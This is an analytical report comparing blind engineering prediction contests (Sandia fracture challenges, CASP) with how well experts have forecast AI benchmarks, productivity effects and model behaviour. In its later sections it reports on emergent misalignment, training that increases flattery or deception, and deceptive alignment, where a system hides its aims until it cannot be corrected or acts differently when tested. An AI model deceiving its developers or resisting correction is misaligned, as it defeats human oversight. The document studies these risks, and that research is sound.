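An average can also describe an outcome that few teams expected. At 1.00 mm, for example, only two of the 20 teams predicted a force between 3 and 5 kN. A client can't average crack paths but can choose the one predicted most often. That would have given the right answer for the titanium sheet, where ten of the 14 teams predicted the correct path at both speeds.

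### Why spread is a poor guide to the error of the average

A client who has only the predictions might use their spread to estimate the error of the average. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an average is s/√n, which gives 0.64 kN for the bar at 1.00 mm. The actual error was more than three times as large. The formula assumes that the teams' errors are independent and centred on the true value, which was not the case here.

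Two sets of Sandia predictions each have a coefficient of variation of 7% when one outlier is left out of each. One set is for the peak force on the titanium sheet in the slow tests, and the other is for the force on the printed bar at 0.50 mm. The average prediction was 11% too high for the titanium but only 0.4% too high for the bar, and nobody could have told from the predictions alone which average to trust.

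A wide spread is still a useful warning. For the printed bar, the error of the average did grow as the predictions moved apart.

### Do more detailed models predict better?

Engineers can make a finite element model finer by dividing the part into smaller pieces. The computer then has more unknowns to solve for, mostly the movements of the points where the pieces meet. A finer model reduces numerical error, but it cannot correct wrong equations for how the metal behaves or an unrealistic representation of the loading pin.

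In the titanium challenge, Boyce and colleagues saw no clear trend towards better predictions from larger models. The models had from 30,000 to about 2.5 million unknowns, although the figure listed for Team A is 3.8 million. Team E used only 90,000, yet its predicted peak force was within 2% of the measured average in the slow test and within 4 N of it in the fast one. However, its simulated sheet softened gradually, while the real ones cracked suddenly. Team A, apparently with the largest model, made the worst overestimate of the round.

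Judging by the individual entries, larger models may have helped somewhat. Of the seven teams that predicted the deformation acceptably up to the peak force, five used models with at least 600,000 unknowns, compared with two of the other seven. With so few teams, this difference could easily be chance. The larger models may also have come from teams with more time or experience.

In a shorter account of the round, Kramer and colleagues report that the successful entries tended to model the pins more realistically, allow the metal's strength to depend on direction, and use both the tensile and the shear tests for calibration. Using a finer grid would not add any of these features, which all concern how well the model represents the test.

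For the printed bar, the two best teams used fine grids. Kramer and colleagues report an average element size of 0.145 mm in the part of the bar that stretched, compared with 0.065 mm for Team B and about 0.042 mm for Team Q. Over the whole force curve, the average error was 3.0% of the peak force for Team Q, 7.0% for Team B and 41% for the worst team. Team Q had 11 times as many unknowns as Team B, but Team B predicted surface strain slightly more accurately.

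Both teams had also calibrated their models with unusual care, using tests along and across the printing direction, on notched bars, and on bars whose rough printed surface had been machined away. This care led Team B to simplify its fracture rule. The rule could distinguish between different combinations of tension and shear, but the team judged that the data could not support this and reduced the rule to a single critical strain.

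These choices did not reliably lead to accurate predictions. Teams D and L also used direction-dependent models and the same three main kinds of test, but they came 15th and 20th of 21 on the force curve. Across all the teams, the average force error was 16.4% with direction-dependent models and 15.8% without them. Kramer and colleagues write in one passage that smaller grid elements seem to go with smaller errors, but in their summary that element size does not correlate with accuracy, so any relationship was weak at most.

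Including pores in a model may help with local predictions. Team R, the only team to include them in its simulated bar, came ninth on force but fourth on strain. That difference is plausible because pores mainly affect what happens close to them. But one team's result can't establish that including pores helps, and most of the other teams didn't use the pore data.

### Did the Sandia teams improve with practice?

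The organisers thought that each of the first three rounds went better than the one before. Predictions of peak force improved from the second round to the third. In the second, six of the 14 teams predicted the titanium sheet's peak force under slow loading to within 10%, whereas in the third, most teams predicted the printed bar's peak force to within 5%.

The evidence for improvement from the first round to the second is weaker. In their shorter account of the titanium round, Kramer and colleagues see less scatter in the early part of the curves than in 2012. But Boyce and colleagues suggest that teams modelled the initial stiffness better in 2012. Both could be true, because the later predictions may have agreed more closely with each other while sharing a larger bias.

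More calibration data may have contributed to the progress. In an overview of the first three rounds, Kramer and colleagues credit the better titanium results to the additional data and to experience from 2012. For the printed bar, the relevance of the data probably mattered more than the amount. The test bars came from the same print run as the challenge bars, and many were pulled in the same direction. Data from the same print run were valuable because the properties the supplier quoted were very different from those of the metal it delivered. But the teams ignored much of the rest of the packet, including most of the measurements of individual specimens.

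The third problem was also easier in some respects. It had no competing crack paths, and the machine gripped the ends of the bar firmly instead of pulling on pins. Nearly all the teams modeled the grips in much the same way, and no approach had a clear advantage. So the most common error of the titanium round had little chance to recur, whether or not the teams had learned from it.

The student teams' results count against experience as the main explanation. *The third Sandia Fracture Challenge: from theory to practice in a classroom setting* (Spear, Czabaj and colleagues, 2019) describes the University of Utah class that supplied seven of the 21 entries. The 20 graduate students had about ten weeks, alongside their weekly homework, and three of them had never taken a course on finite element models. None of the students or their three advisers had entered a Sandia challenge before. Three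 of the seven teams still reached the top five on either force or strain.

Eight teams made at least one of those lists, and a third of all the entries came from Utah, so three places is about what one would expect if the students were as good as everyone else. They also had help from their advisers, who specialised in simulating fracture. The advisers drew the computer models of the specimens and made the first calibration of how the metal stretches. The result suggests that newcomers with good supervision could match teams that had entered before, at least on this problem.

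Practice did not stop careless mistakes either. Six of the 21 teams found errors in their submissions after seeing the results. Some admitted that they had checked their work less thoroughly than they would for a real application.

Experience looks like an even weaker explanation after the fourth challenge. When a punch broke aluminium mainly in shear, even the best first predictions of the critical speed were off by about 20 to 30%. All the teams came from Sandia, and several of the laboratory's modellers from the third round co-wrote Kramer and colleagues' paper on the fourth. Unfamiliar loading and a shortage of shear data explain the large errors better than a loss of skill.

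Sandia's rounds cannot be used to tell these explanations apart, because the metal, shape, loading, data and mix of teams all changed each time. To measure whether engineers are improving, an organiser would have to repeatedly set problems of similar difficulty.

### The protein contests

A blind contest in biology comes closer to doing that. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), research groups predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure, which has needed little change since 1994. Every two years, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have measured or are about to measure but have not released. The organisers publish the amino acid sequences, the groups submit predicted shapes, and independent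 assessors compare these with the measurements.

One of the main scores, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100:

GDT_TS = (F₁ + F₂ + F₄ + F₈) / 4

Each F is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position is within 1, 2, 4 or 8 ångströms of the measured one. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom.

According to the call for proteins for CASP's 2026 round, 2018 was the first year in which groups got the overall fold of most proteins right. In 2020, the AI company DeepMind entered AlphaFold2, a deep learning system trained on known protein structures. The median of the best scores rose above 90, and many predictions were about as accurate as an experiment. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes the prediction of single proteins as largely solved since 2020.

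Thirteen rounds had come before that result, so repetition alone did not produce it. The contest let everyone see that the new method worked on proteins whose structures were still secret, and other groups quickly adopted it. In 2022, methods built on AlphaFold brought a similarly large improvement in predicting complexes, in which several proteins fit together. By 2024, the large majority of methods in the contest used some version of AlphaFold.

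In 2024, scores for single proteins almost stopped rising, probably because the measurements are not exact enough to show further gains. Predictions of protein complexes still had room for improvement. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy.

Predictions for RNA, a different kind of chain molecule, showed no apparent improvement from the first round to the second. Unless a related structure was already known, almost all the predictions were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that biologists have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so the programs have less data to train on. Fracture engineers also have little data. Each Sandia round tested one or two shapes and gave the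 teams a few dozen calibration tests, whereas CASP had collected about 1,300 test cases by 2026.

Even CASP's scores are not perfectly comparable from one round to the next. For 2026, the organisers sought out problems that the latest version of AlphaFold gets wrong, so a lower average score would not mean that the methods had become worse.

#### Choosing instead of averaging

Many of the best protein groups now generate many candidate structures and try to pick the most accurate one. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories of the 2026 contest this way, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side, evaluates their answers and selects from them. First places don't show how accurate the winning structures were,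 but the approach avoids the main weakness of averaging, because one good candidate is enough even if most of the others share an error.

The difficulty is recognising the good candidate. In 2024, organisers gave every group about 8,000 ready-made structures for each of many proteins and complexes. This helped some weaker groups but did not generally make predictions more accurate. The groups that produced the best individual structures for complexes had no strong advantage in ranking their own candidates.

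Choosing among predictions is nevertheless more practical for proteins than it would have been in the Sandia challenge. CASP (2026) describes groups' accuracy estimates for their own predicted structures as consistently reliable. A client choosing among the titanium predictions would have had only the teams' uncertainty bounds to go by, and those were a poor guide.

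## How well have experts predicted AI results before seeing them?

Experts have predicted some AI results accurately and others very badly. A survey of 421 people predicted the 2025 scores on two difficult AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) almost exactly. Economists and machine-learning experts expected AI tools to cut programmers' task times in a 2025 trial by nearly 40%, but the tasks took 19% longer. When researchers guessed which of two ideas for improving language models would work better, their majority vote was right 49% of the time, about the same as chance.

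Predictions about AI may concern what a system can do, how it will behave, or what will happen once people use it. Forecasters have had the most practice predicting capabilities, because companies publish benchmark scores with nearly every new model.

### What AI systems can do

The most exact predictions concern training loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, so they can train several small models, fit a curve and extend it to a large one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described doing this in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It used the formula

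L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models' results. The largest of those models used about a ten-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and it closely matched the final loss.

Loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Because one company made these predictions about its own model, they don't show how widely experts' predictions would spread.

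A loss curve also covers only the first stage of building a modern system. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names three other sources of recent progress: further training by trial and error, more computation while the model works on an answer, and software that lets the model act as an agent.

#### Benchmark scores

Forecasters outside the companies don't have the small models, so they have to rely on published scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how 421 of them did in a survey by the AI Digest. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

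| Benchmark | Type of problem | Score before the forecasts | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |

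These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change, though the FrontierMath one was easier than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record from 2% to 24%. The organisers updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after it opened, so some respondents started from older figures than others. The RE-Bench result is a little uncertain because it comes from one model on five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

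The largest error was on Cybench. Some respondents argued that the problems were hard, without extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because high scores might suggest that their models were dangerous.

Forecasters in an earlier tournament did much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 settled questions out of the 172 the institute asked in 2022. The 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The table shows the average probability each group gave four AI results that later happened.

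| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are not independent evidence, because faster progress in language models made all of them more likely. Still, both groups clearly expected slower progress than occurred. They overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

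Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys 60 superforecasters and more than 330 AI scientists, economists and other specialists. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The error is less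 dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

The panel made a similar error a few months later. It predicted the length, in human expert time, of the longest software tasks that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a model from Anthropic reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The forecasts may prove close to the final figure only if progress nearly stops for the rest of the year.

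#### Unsolved mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off on research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has not yet formally recognised it. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

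LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of about 20% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2030, despite some differences in what they knew. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 40% because he had seen a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution might be a year and a half away. Other panellists might not have seen it.

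The question also depended on the Clay institute's rule of waiting at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, and we can infer very little from that about how soon he expected AI to find a proof. A panellist who shared his view of AI but had not read the rules could have given a much higher number.

#### Forecasts that were too fast

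Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-Bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%.

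The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combine them. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of first grouping them by subject, gave an average of 75% even before the revision. But their conclusion that events moved more slowly than the scenario predicted is more believable because it goes against their own interest.

In Todd's tally of forecasts from the past 18 months, nearly everyone else underestimated AI progress, superforecasters and the general public most of all. He chose which forecasts to include, so his tally is less systematic than the tournament's. He gives a plausible explanation for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or slow down again. He often forecast something in between, and it stayed fast. Many forecasters probably faced the same choice. If so, their errors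 have a common cause, and averaging their forecasts could not have removed them.

#### Which research idea will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers which of two competing ideas from published papers had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The two ideas might be methods for getting past a model's safety training, for example. The researchers read written descriptions of the ideas without the results, and five specialists in the relevant topic judged each of 45 pairs. These were blind predictions of results that already existed, which Lambe's scheme calls Class C.

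The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs. The sample is small, and a group that could pick the winner 60% of the time would do this badly about one time in 12. The pairs were also unusually hard. Even so, the result gives no evidence that five specialists voting together can do better than chance.

They didn't agree much either. Each researcher's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which sounds high until one works out what coin tosses would give. If five people answer at random, the majority contains three, four or five of them, with probabilities of 20/32, 10/32 and 2/32. The average share in the majority is

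(3 × 20 + 4 × 10 + 5 × 2) / (32 × 5) ≈ 69%

The specialists therefore agreed only slightly more than people guessing at random would, and that slight agreement didn't help them find the right answer.

An AI system did better after training on past results. General-purpose models performed about as well as chance, but a version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search the literature got 29 of the same 45 right, and 77% of the full set of 1,585. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that much smaller models can also beat the leading general-purpose models at this task after similar training. The improvement seems to come from practice on thousands of comparisons with known outcomes, which no human researcher gets.

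### How AI systems will behave

Researchers have collected far fewer advance predictions of behaviour. The best-known case is emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned (further trained) language models on code with security holes, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some encouraged users to harm themselves or said that AI should enslave humans.

Before publishing, the researchers described the experiment to other people and asked them to predict the result. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that people in this "little survey" did not expect the result and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by researchers who later reproduced the effect, says the survey showed that experts found the result highly unexpected.

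The survey is good evidence of surprise, but it doesn't show how far off a numerical prediction would have been, partly because the right number is hard to determine. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the usual measure, a single rate of misaligned answers, depends on which questions researchers ask, who or what judges the answers, and where they set the threshold. Two models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways, and a model that has simply become less competent can also look misaligned.

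The effect is also more fragile than it first seemed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure the models almost immediately, but much of this apparent cure came from differences in answer length in the training data. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could again be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A forecaster who fully understood the main effect could still have missed this detail.

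#### Predicting misbehaviour from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) posed a large set of blind forecasting questions to AI systems. Each question names a model, a set of training data and a type of misbehaviour, such as flattering the user or deceiving them. The forecaster gives the probability that training on those data will make the misbehaviour clearly more common. The researchers then compare the forecasts with the behaviour of models they have trained.

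The final test was deliberately unfamiliar, with five models more capable than any in the practice questions and training data the forecasters had not seen. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of cases.

Leading AI models did badly when simply asked for a probability. On a set in which half the cases had gone wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 51.0%. Models asked to predict their own behaviour ranked the cases worse than chance. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), AI forecasting agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters by July on a standard set of questions about world events, but that general skill evidently didn't carry over to these cases.

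Chen and colleagues got better results by breaking the question into parts. An AI system inspected the training data and rated how consistently the data encouraged the particular misbehaviour and how broadly they encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often that type of misbehaviour had increased in earlier cases and how often the model to be trained already showed it. This method was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced set.

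It also gave reasonably good probabilities. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared gap between each probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the misbehaviour increased and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = Σ(p − y)² / n

Lower scores are better. Someone who always answered with the overall rate, 22%, would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The combined method scored 0.134, roughly a fifth lower. That is a real improvement, but a developer relying on the method would still get many individual cases wrong.

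The method even beat a forecaster that was given results from weaker models trained on the same data. But that forecaster was a general-purpose model working without the statistical step, so the comparison doesn't show that results from weaker models are useless. It is also unclear whether the method predicts misbehaviour beyond the multiple-choice questions Chen and colleagues used to measure it. Removing suspicious training examples usually improved models' answers to those questions but had no clear benefit in open conversation.

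### What happens when people use AI

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compares the results with several sets of predictions.

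| Who estimated the effect | When | Average change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | Without seeing the results | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | Without seeing the results | −38% |
| The 16 programmers | Before each draw | −24% |
| The 16 programmers | After the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | | +19% |

The economists and machine-learning experts had almost the same average forecast, but both averages were wrong by nearly 60 percentage points. The trial was small, with a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%, but even the lower end is about 40 points from what the experts expected.

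Becker and colleagues had told the experts about the trial's design, the software projects and the programmers' experience with AI tools, and paid them more for accurate answers. Even so, the experts may have expected an effect similar to that in earlier experiments, where AI made programmers 21% or 56% faster on artificial tasks, such as building a very simple web server. The projects in this trial were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers already knew the work well, and the AI tools lacked much of the background.

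The programmers also got the direction of AI's effect wrong, even after weeks of using the tools. They were much better at comparing tasks. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. In the terms used for the engineering contests, their predictions had a large bias but showed considerable skill.

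#### The answer moved

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for ten returning programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The trial therefore probably missed the cases where AI helped most and understated the time saved.

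This doesn't make the original forecasts accurate, because they concerned the early-2025 tools. But it does mean that a prediction about the effect of AI needs a date, and that good measurements may become harder to make as more people depend on the technology and become less willing to take part in tests. Tests of a footing on soft clay don't have this problem.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027, which nobody can check yet. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects this is because they remembered how far people's impressions had differed from the measurements in the first trial.

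#### Money, risk and public opinion

Forecasters have had mixed results on the wider effects of AI. The 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic respondents did with the outdated one, would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

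*AI 2027* was closer on revenue than on benchmarks. It predicted $18 billion for the leading company in 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. By September 2026 its revenue forecast had fallen behind too. It predicted $38 billion, but Anthropic's annual revenue rate was about $65 billion.

The same 421 people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with little training.

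Predictions that little would change have held up better. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. This was fairly easy to predict, because large economic changes within a year or two are rare.

### How many resemble the engineering exercises?

Only two of the exercises with human experts, the programmer trial and the comparison of research ideas, clearly match the engineering challenges in having several teams, identical information and a measured answer.

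| Exercise | Several independent forecasters? | Same information? | Measured answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pairs of research ideas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misbehaviour from training data | AI systems only | Yes, for the simpler methods | Yes |
| Emergent misalignment survey | Yes | Unclear | Yes, but it depends on the measure |
| Survey of 421 forecasters | Yes | No | For nearly all questions |
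| 2022 tournament | No, participants discussed their forecasts | No | For 38 of 172 questions so far |
| LEAP | Yes | No | For a few questions so far |
| *AI 2027* | No, one group | Not applicable | For many predictions |
| GPT-4's training loss | No, one company | Not applicable | Yes |

In the panels and surveys, everyone answers the same question but draws on their own knowledge. That is sensible if the aim is the best possible forecast, but it makes disagreement harder to interpret, because two forecasters may differ only in what they have read.

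The two qualifying studies also required far less work from their experts. Sandia's teams spent months calibrating models and running simulations. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study averaged nine minutes per pair, had no calibration tests to work from, and had to pick a winner without saying how sure they were.

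## What does the engineering record imply for predictions about untested AI systems?

The engineering record is a reason to be less trusting of confident predictions about AI systems in untested conditions, whether they are predictions of safety or disaster. It doesn't show which is more likely. Most structures stand even though engineers often predict strength badly, but the methods that keep them standing work less well for AI.

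No published work seems to draw this inference from blind engineering challenges, so the version examined here is new. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) comes closest. It follows CASP and similar contests in testing whether AI systems can predict laboratory results, so the AI system makes the predictions rather than being their subject. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies a hypothetical engineering example to AI safety. The builders of the longest bridge ever must choose between steel and concrete, and their simulation favours steel but models it less reliably than concrete. The paper uses this example to argue that AI developers should consider how well they understand the ways a design could fail, as well as how likely failure seems.

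### The argument and its weak points

1. Engineers in blind challenges mostly had well-developed theory, test data on the same material or equipment, and a problem only modestly different from ones they knew.
2. Their predictions still often differed far more than repeated tests did, and their uncertainty bounds often missed the result.
3. People who predict how AI systems will behave in untested conditions have weaker theory and often have to extrapolate further.
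4. Weaker theory and longer extrapolation usually make predictions less accurate, without making forecasters doubtful enough to compensate.
5. Confident predictions about AI in untested conditions therefore deserve less trust than equally confident predictions in engineering.

The engineers' theory was sometimes less mature than the argument assumes. Engineers understand how steel stretches but have no accepted law for how it tears, so a critic could say that the Sandia teams were nearly as ignorant as AI forecasters. The slow, smooth airflow case best answers this objection, because teams disagreed widely about it even though nobody disputes the equations. The teams usually had to extrapolate only modestly, as with the printed bars.

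The predictions also didn't diverge everywhere, as the hospital roof and the bending of the pile showed. Experts mostly went wrong when the answer depended on something their data didn't determine.

The claim that AI has weaker theory is easy to support for models' behaviour but harder to support for some other quantities. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares AI developers to medieval alchemists or, more politely, to early metallurgists, who recorded which recipes worked but could not predict an alloy's crystal structure. These comparisons are too sweeping for training loss, which OpenAI predicted closely from much smaller models, but nobody has a comparable method for predicting whether a model will deceive its users.

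*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a formal reason why watching an AI system may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. If two accounts of the system's internal model both explain every choice it has made in one domain, but imply different choices after conditions change, an observer cannot tell from the old choices which account is right. The paper calls a system weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision in the new conditions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The Sandia teams had the same problem in 2012, when two very different values for the point at which steel fails both fitted the tensile tests.

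This limit applies to observers who rely on behaviour alone. Researchers can also look inside an AI model, but they may not be able to use what they find. Sandia gave the 2012 teams photographs of the steel's grain structure, and none of them built a model up from that scale.

Predictions can be good despite weak theory when there are plenty of results from similar problems. AlphaFold2 predicted protein shapes by learning from known structures, and forecasters predicted some benchmark scores well by extending a trend. Somebody predicting how the first AI system with a new and dangerous ability will behave has no results from similar systems to draw on.

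The argument about confidence rests on how teams set their bounds. Teams widened them for the torn bars, but not nearly enough, and the groups in the carbon storage study submitted ranges that they themselves thought were too narrow. AI forecasters might be less overconfident.

If the steps hold, they support only a comparison. They don't justify applying the failure rate of the titanium teams' bounds to AI, because the questions, experts and incentives all differ.

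### Is the comparison fair?

The challenges probably make experts look worse than they are, because organisers choose awkward cases. Sandia deliberately designed its first two specimens so that it was hard to tell which path the crack would take, and a sensible designer would avoid such a shape. Everyday engineering predictions are presumably better. However, a footing on clay is an everyday problem, and engineers' predictions for one were very poor. Awkward cases are also harder to avoid in AI, because the public can put a chatbot into almost any situation, and some users deliberately look for ones it handles badly.

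The teams were also volunteers. Sandia National Laboratories' *Engineering success by predicting failure* describes the challenges as a friendly competition, and the 2012 teams received no direct funding. A company deciding whether to release an AI system can spend far more on predicting how it will behave, but it may be just as rushed if a competitor is about to release something similar.

Clerical mistakes should count for less, since a second reader could have caught the force that was ten times too small. But they explain the most extreme entries better than they explain the general disagreement. Even without that entry, the titanium predictions varied widely.

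Most teams correctly predicted the crack paths, a qualitative result, and this is a more serious difficulty for the argument. Many important questions about AI are also qualitative, such as whether a system will try to avoid being switched off. If experts can usually answer such questions correctly, their disagreement over numbers matters less.

But the teams did better on the printed bar, which had one obvious weak spot, than on the titanium sheet, where two kinds of failure were closely matched. An AI system in training may also face competing pressures, for example to be honest and to please the person rating its answers. Emergent misalignment was also a qualitative result, and it surprised the experts.

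The comparison with engineering also understates how hard it is to forecast what AI systems will do. Engineers could run the test afterwards and find out who was right, but nobody could safely do that to settle a disagreement about whether an AI system would take control from humans if it could.

The other difference is that an AI system might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a steel bar tears the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Yudkowsky points out that you can't learn whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten dollars, because a thief would wait for the billion. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a version of this called deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' aims until they can no longer correct it. Engineers often had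 incomplete calibration data, but the metal did not skew the data toward reassuring results, as a deceptive AI system would.

### Why structures stand up anyway

Although predictions of strength can be poor, bridges and buildings rarely collapse, because engineers don't rely on predictions alone. They also use safety factors, proof tests and redundancy, and each has a partial counterpart in AI.

#### Safety factors

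A safety factor is the ratio between the load that a structure should be able to carry and the load that the designer allows on it. If the designer has misjudged the strength, the real margin is

real margin = safety factor × (true strength / predicted strength)

A structure stands as long as its real margin, the load it can carry divided by the load the designer allows, is above 1. The footing on soft clay carried 205 kN. With a safety factor of 3, a designer who believed the median prediction of 333 kN would allow a load of 111 kN. The real margin would be 1.85 instead of 3, and the footing would stand. A designer who believed the highest prediction would allow 746 kN, more than three times what the ground could bear.

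A safety factor of 3 protects against overestimating strength by up to a factor of three. Engineers can choose a sensible factor because they have built many similar structures and know roughly how wrong their estimates tend to be. They also measure strength in kilonewtons, a unit in which doubling the number means doubling the strength.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) similarly proposes that AI developers show a margin between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities, measured by performance on simpler or related tasks. An example safety framework from METR, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also calls for safety margins. The *Code of Practice* (2025) itself commits companies that sign it to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed.

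But we don't know how to convert a test score into a level of danger, so we can't say that a model that solves 40% of a set of hacking problems is 40% of the way to causing a disaster. An engineer would choose the factor using a long record of how far such scores have misled people, and nobody has one. The margin can also disappear quickly. Expert forecasters expected models to reach one score in 2030, but a model reached it soon after they made the forecast. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* suggests more frequent inspections where a large margin is impractical, and developers can copy that more easily than the factor.

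#### Proof tests

In a proof test, engineers load a structure beyond anything they expect in service before anyone uses it. If a tank holds one and a half times its working pressure, its owner can be fairly confident in it without understanding why it held, which is a great advantage when theory is weak. The test works because pressures lie on a single scale, so surviving a high one is good evidence about all the lower ones. It also works because the tank changes little from one day to the next, although corrosion or fatigue can weaken it over time. The test itself must not damage the tank.

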